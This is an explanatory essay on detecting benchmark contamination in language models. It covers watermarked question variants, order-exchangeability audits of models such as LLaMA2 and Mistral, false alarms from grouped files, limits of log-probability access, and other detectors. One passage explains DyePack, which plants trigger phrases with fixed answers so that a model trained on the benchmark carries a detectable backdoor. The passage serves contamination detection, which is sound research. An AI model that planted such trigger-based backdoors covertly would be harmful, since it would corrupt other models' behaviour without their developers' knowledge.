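Benchmark makers can make contamination much easier to detect by adding random marks to the file before they publish it. This is the same idea as the newspaper's random number, and two methods from 2025 apply it to benchmarks.

*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) addresses the single-copy problem with rephrased questions. The benchmark's makers use a language model to write several versions of each question, each with a watermark (a slight statistical bias in word choice that depends on a secret key). They publish one version and keep the others private. To test a suspect model, they compare the probabilities it assigns to the public and private versions of each question. If they chose the public version at random, a model that never saw it should not systematically assign it a higher probability.

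Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi planted four benchmarks in training data, once each, and detected all four with their method, STAMP, although the benchmarks made up less than 0.001% of the tokens. The single copies of BoolQ and HellaSwag that the order test missed made up a similar share of their training data, but the experiments used different models and data, so this isn't a direct comparison. STAMP's design has a clear advantage because it compares the public and private wording of each question and so doesn't depend on the model memorizing the order of the questions. It should therefore still work if a developer shuffles them before training. However, STAMP needs log probabilities, and it doesn't solve the challenge set by Oren and colleagues, whose test files have no private versions.

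Many providers don't offer log probabilities. *DyePack*, by Cheng, Wang and colleagues, avoids the need for them by using backdoors. A backdoor is a trained association between a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and a particular response. The benchmark's makers add extra questions containing a trigger and give them all the same randomly chosen answer, such as C. A model that trains on the benchmark learns to answer C when the trigger appears. The makers can then ask a suspect model new questions containing the trigger and check whether it answers C.

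A clean model might favour C by chance, so the method uses several triggers, each with its own random answer. Suppose there are eight triggers and ten possible answers. A clean model's favourite answer matches the chosen one with probability 1/10 for each trigger, so the chance of at least seven matches is

8 × (1/10)⁷ × (9/10) + (1/10)⁸ ≈ 0.00000073

or 0.000073%. This is the false positive rate that Cheng and colleagues report for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. They tested five models on three datasets and detected every contaminated one. With eight triggers, the false positive rate on Big-Bench-Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, was 0.000017%. On Alpaca, where answers are free text, it was 0.127% with six triggers.

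Like STAMP, DyePack doesn't depend on the order of the questions. But its marks are easier to find, because a developer who inspects the file may notice the trigger phrases or the wrong answers and delete those questions.

Neither method works for benchmarks already published without marks, which include BoolQ, GSM8K, MMLU and most other established benchmarks.

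## Audits of released models, and the false alarms they exposed

Auditors of released models can't shuffle a benchmark before training the way Oren and colleagues did in the planted experiments. They have to use the file in its existing order, even where questions are grouped.

### The 2023 audit

Oren and colleagues audited four publicly available models: Meta's LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, EleutherAI's Pythia-1.4B, and OpenAI's GPT-2 XL. They used at most 5,000 examples per benchmark, split each benchmark into 50 shards, and shuffled each shard 250 times. These settings let them test 65 files on a 7-billion-parameter model in under 24 hours.

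They also checked each file for signs of a meaningful order, such as numbered questions. As a negative control, they tested BioMedLM, a model known not to have seen the benchmarks because it was trained only on biomedical text from PubMed. If the order of a file made it more probable for any model, BioMedLM should have shown the effect too. The table gives the p-values. The MMLU row combines results from 43 files.

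| Benchmark | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B | Pythia-1.4B | GPT-2 XL | BioMedLM (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.318 | 0.001 | 0.686 | 0.929 | 0.795 |
| BoolQ | 0.421 | 0.543 | 0.861 | 0.903 | 0.946 |
| GSM8K | 0.594 | 0.507 | 0.619 | 0.770 | 0.975 |
| LAMBADA | 0.284 | 0.944 | 0.969 | 0.084 | 0.427 |
| Natural Questions | 0.912 | 0.700 | 0.948 | 0.463 | 0.595 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.513 | 0.638 | 0.364 | 0.902 | 0.236 |
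| PIQA | 0.877 | 0.966 | 0.956 | 0.959 | 0.619 |
| MMLU | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.362 | – | – |

Apart from MMLU, the only low p-value is 0.001, for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Dividing the usual 0.05 threshold by 38, the number of p-values in the table, gives 0.0013. A value printed as 0.001 could be anything from 0.0005 to 0.0015, so it could fall on either side of that threshold. Oren and colleagues call the result borderline and don't claim that Mistral trained on ARC.

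"Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models" infers from its experiments with planted test sets that the models are unlikely to have seen most of these test sets more than 2 to 10 times. This is a large extrapolation because the paper's own model was trained on 20 billion tokens and LLaMA2 on about 2 trillion, so ten copies of a test set would be a hundred times smaller as a share of LLaMA2's training data. Larger models memorize more, which would work against this difference, but nobody measured how the two effects balance.

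There are also more high p-values than one would expect if the files were exchangeable and the models uncontaminated. Twelve of the 35 values outside the MMLU row are above 0.9, rather than the expected three or four. Results for different models on the same file aren't independent, so the excess may be due to chance. But if models assign slightly higher probability to shuffled versions of some of these files, the test will be less likely to detect contamination in them.

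### False alarms in MMLU

MMLU is a collection of 57 test files, one per subject. When Oren and colleagues tested the files separately, three history files gave extremely low p-values for nearly every model:

| High school file | Questions | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B | Pythia-1.4B | GPT-2 XL | BioMedLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European history | 165 | 0.009 | 1e-38 | 1e-38 | 1e-38 | 1e-38 |
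| US history | 204 | 1e-38 | 1e-38 | 1e-38 | 1e-38 | 0.001 |
| World history | 237 | 1e-38 | 1e-38 | 1e-38 | 1e-38 | 1e-38 |

As in the planted experiments, 1e-38 stands for a value that rounded to zero. The rounding may be coarser here, because the full list of MMLU results has no values between 1e-38 and 0.001. GPT-2 XL is older than MMLU, and BioMedLM trained only on PubMed, so neither can have memorized the files. If only LLaMA2 or Mistral had produced these results, they would look like strong proof of contamination.

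Oren and colleagues suspect that these files aren't exchangeable but don't give a cause. The most likely cause is that consecutive questions share passages. The questions resemble those on American Advanced Placement history exams, where several questions in a row refer to the same historical document. Many MMLU history questions include such a document in full. A model can predict the second copy of a document almost perfectly from the first, but shuffling the questions often moves the first copy out of the model's context.

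To get an overall result for MMLU, Oren and colleagues dropped the 14 files on which the test flagged either of the two controls, BioMedLM and GPT-2. Thirteen of the 56 files in their published list have a control p-value of 0.05 or less. The list omits professional law, which is presumably the fourteenth. Even if all 57 files were exchangeable, testing two controls at a 5% threshold would be expected to flag five or six by chance, so the filter probably removed some exchangeable files too.

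They combined the p-values of the other 43 files with Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms:

F = −2 × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p₄₃)

If the p-values are independent and no file is contaminated, F follows a chi-squared distribution with 86 degrees of freedom, twice the number of files. The method can combine many weak results into stronger evidence. For example, two p-values of 0.1 combine to 0.056. The combined p-value was 0.014 for LLaMA2, 0.011 for Mistral and 0.362 for Pythia.

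Oren and colleagues say that these values are no longer proof of contamination, because they chose the files by a rule of thumb after seeing results on the same text, and the p-values may not be independent. A file can also pass the filter without being exchangeable. LLaMA2 and Mistral are several times larger than GPT-2 XL and probably better at using one question to predict the next, so they may respond to weak grouping that the controls don't detect. Pythia, which is about the size of GPT-2 XL, shows no effect. This pattern could reflect either contamination of the two newer models or leftover grouping. The main evidence for contamination is Meta's own study of LLaMA2, which found mild MMLU contamination.

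### Multilingual benchmarks without a control

*Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram, 2024) applied the test to seven models and seven benchmarks and flagged 45 of the 49 model-benchmark pairs as contaminated. The models were Aya-23-8B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Gemma 2 9B. For each benchmark, the researchers took 5,000 items spread evenly across its languages, split them into 48 shards and shuffled each shard 768 times. This took 15 days on eight H100 processors.

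Ahuja and colleagues counted a p-value below 1/769, or 0.0013, as contamination. At that threshold, 49 clean pairs would produce a false alarm in about one of every 16 such studies, so chance can't explain 45 positive results. Either the models had seen nearly all the benchmarks or the files weren't exchangeable, and they report no negative control that could distinguish between these two explanations.

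At least two of the benchmarks group related items. XQuAD has 1,190 questions about 240 paragraphs from SQuAD, and it lists the questions about each paragraph together, five on average. FLORES has about 3,000 sentences from 842 web articles and keeps sentences from the same article together. A model that had never seen either file would still assign these orders a higher probability than shuffled ones, as with the MMLU history questions. All seven models tested positive on both benchmarks.

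Combining languages in one sample can also cause a false alarm. FLORES covers about 200 languages, so an even sample of 5,000 items has about 25 per language, and a shard of 104 items covers four or five languages. If the items are grouped by language, shuffling a shard mixes the languages, and any multilingual model will assign the shuffled order a lower probability. The paper doesn't say how Ahuja and colleagues ordered their sample. Drawing the items in random order would remove the grouping, but it would also remove the published order that the test relies on.

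The results for XNLI and XStoryCloze are harder to dismiss. In an earlier study that Ahuja and colleagues cite, three older models passed on both benchmarks, while all seven newer ones failed. If both studies prepared the data in the same way, the difference suggests contamination, although the newer models may also be better at exploiting grouped items. Ahuja and colleagues also conclude that contamination happens before instruction tuning, because base and tuned versions always got the same verdict. Grouped items would also produce this agreement, since a tuned model inherits most of its predictions from the base model.

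The 45 positives are therefore pairs to investigate. A good next step would be to run the test on a multilingual model whose training data is known to exclude these benchmarks.

### Medical benchmarks and the value of a control

Xu and colleagues used controls in their June 2026 audit of benchmarks with questions about medical images. They tested four open image-and-text models on three benchmarks, and added a fifth, MedGemma, for a copy of a fourth benchmark, OmniMedVQA. Their main control was BLIP-2, a general image-and-text model from 2023 with no documented training on medical questions.

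They also repeated the test after sorting each file by a hash, a scrambled code computed from each example's identifier. This order is unrelated to the published one. The table shows the p-values for the cases they initially flagged.

| Model and benchmark | Published order | BLIP-2, published order | Same model, hash order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision on PathVQA | 0.002 | 0.0016 | 0.44 |
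| Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE-En | 0.0005 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Five models on OmniMedVQA | 0.0001 or less to 0.0028 | 1.000 | 0.33 to 0.94 |

In an earlier draft, Xu and colleagues treated the PathVQA result as contamination. They withdrew that claim when BLIP-2, a control model, gave nearly the same p-value, and now suspect that the file groups questions by their source slide. They kept the SLAKE-En finding because BLIP-2 and a second control, InstructBLIP, showed nothing unusual on that benchmark. The SLAKE-En result also remains significant at the 5% level after correction for all 27 combinations of model and benchmark in the audit.

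The hash test can't separate memorization from grouping, although Xu and colleagues present it as a further check that the SLAKE-En result passed. Sorting by hash destroys the order a model may have memorized and also breaks up groups of similar questions, so the p-value should return to normal in either case. It did so for both SLAKE-En and PathVQA, which they consider a false alarm, and only the controls distinguish the two results.

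A positive result from a control is also more convincing than a negative one. If a clean model assigns higher likelihood to the published order, the order itself must be the cause, but a negative result may only mean that the model is too weak to detect the grouping. BLIP-2 is a less certain control than BioMedLM because SLAKE and PathVQA were public before its release, and it is considered clean only because it has no documented medical training.

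The OmniMedVQA result looks weaker on closer inspection. BLIP-2's p-value of 1.000 means practically every shuffle scored at least as high as the published order. Unless most of the scores were tied, that result is as unlikely for an exchangeable file as a p-value of 0.0005. It suggests the order of the file affects BLIP-2 as well, but in the opposite direction. Xu and colleagues call BLIP-2 clean here and treat the benchmark as contaminated. The copy they tested contains only a training split, so a developer who trained on it may have done nothing wrong.

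A more basic reason to doubt Xu and colleagues' score is that their paper doesn't give the formula for it. Oren and colleagues run the model on every shuffle, whereas Xu and colleagues save one number per question and compute the score of each new shuffle from the saved numbers. If they added these numbers, every order would have the same total and every p-value would be 1, so the formula must depend on position.

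Such a formula could detect that the questions a model finds easy are clustered in one part of the file, but not that one question makes the next more probable, because the model never reads the questions together. So even the SLAKE-En result isn't clear evidence that Qwen2.5-VL memorized the order of the file.

The control also exposed problems with two other detectors in the audit. One flagged questions whose Min-K%++ scores (a refinement of Min-K% Prob) were much higher for one model than for the others. On SLAKE-En, it flagged about 19% of questions for CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, and about 20% for BLIP-2. The other detector compared the 25 questions that were unusually easy for each model. The lists for CheXagent and BLIP-2 were identical, so a shared list is not evidence of shared medical training data.

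### Access to log probabilities

All of these audits used models with public weights, so the auditors could compute any log probability they needed. Auditors of commercial models depend on the log probabilities the provider returns.

OpenAI's older Completions service had an option that returned the prompt with its log probabilities. In 2023 the company announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it had no plans to release new models publicly through that service. Later that year, users reported that the option had stopped working for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which left it available only for the base models davinci-002 and babbage-002. OpenAI's documentation lists only these three models for the service.

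An unofficial list, *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all three, and OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* gives 23 October for fine-tuned versions of the two base models. If OpenAI kept to these dates, it no longer offers any model on which an outsider could run the test directly.

The newer chat service returns log probabilities only for the tokens the model generates, as OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains. This kind of access is more common. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, returned log probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely output tokens. These included all available xAI models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series.

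In principle, an auditor could calculate the score of a supplied text by extending the prompt one token at a time and looking up the probability of each next token in the returned list of most likely tokens. Scoring 1,000 questions of 100 tokens each, in the published order and 25 shuffles, would take 2.6 million requests. The method would also fail whenever the correct token was missing from the list, which would happen most often with improbable tokens, the most informative ones.

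*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, November 2026) classifies the exchangeability test as "gray-box" because it needs log probabilities. The paper's own method uses only the model's output. It gives a model the beginning of a document and asks for the next token, then repeats the request with excerpts from three similar documents placed before it. The excerpts tend to help the model predict the right token if it hasn't seen the dataset, and to hinder it if it has memorized the document.

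The score is the share of changed answers that got worse. In one example from Pythia-410M, adding context to a patent text from the training data corrected 2 tokens and worsened 11, a score of 0.85. For a patent text from 2025, it corrected 10 and worsened 1, a score of 0.09. Only about 10% of tokens change, so Lau and colleagues concentrate on words that also occur in the excerpts. Testing 16 positions in each of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 requests.

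On 11 open models, the method separated training datasets from unseen ones with an average AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.56 to 0.73 for earlier methods that use only model output. But most of the unseen datasets were newer than the training data, so differences in topic and style may explain part of this result. The method does not produce a p-value.

Lau and colleagues' method didn't work well on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and produced the right token at only about 1% of positions. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that were probably in the training data scored close to the 2026 controls. The method also requires writing the beginning of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow for newer models.

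### How other detectors perform

Detectors that need log probabilities but don't rely on order can also fail. In June 2026, *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert) tested three of them on models with up to 27 billion parameters. They gave the right answer in 201 of 335 audits, or 60%. This figure depends on the mix of models and datasets and counts "uncertain" verdicts as failures, so it doesn't estimate how often an accusation would be correct.

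LLM Dataset Inference compares a suspect dataset with similar text that the model has not seen. It worked well when the two sets came from the same source, but it wrongly flagged all three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, as having trained on the training splits of MMLU and DROP, a reading benchmark. Zarzecki and colleagues had used the test splits as the unseen text, and they suspect that differences in difficulty or style between the splits caused the error. The false alarm over MMLU's history files also came from a property of the benchmark rather than of the model.

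Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates its own comparison text, which requires more data than a benchmark usually contains. It was right in 12 of 32 cases with 2,000 texts per dataset, and in 23 with a generator trained on nearly the full datasets. CoDeC measures how often examples from the same dataset lower a model's confidence. It roughly separated training sources from unseen benchmarks but gave almost the same scores to the training and test splits of a single dataset.

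Zarzecki and colleagues did not include the exchangeability test, so the 60% is not evidence about its reliability. OLMo 2 would be a hard case for the test because the model's later training included the training split of GSM8K, and the test would not detect those questions if the developers shuffled them.
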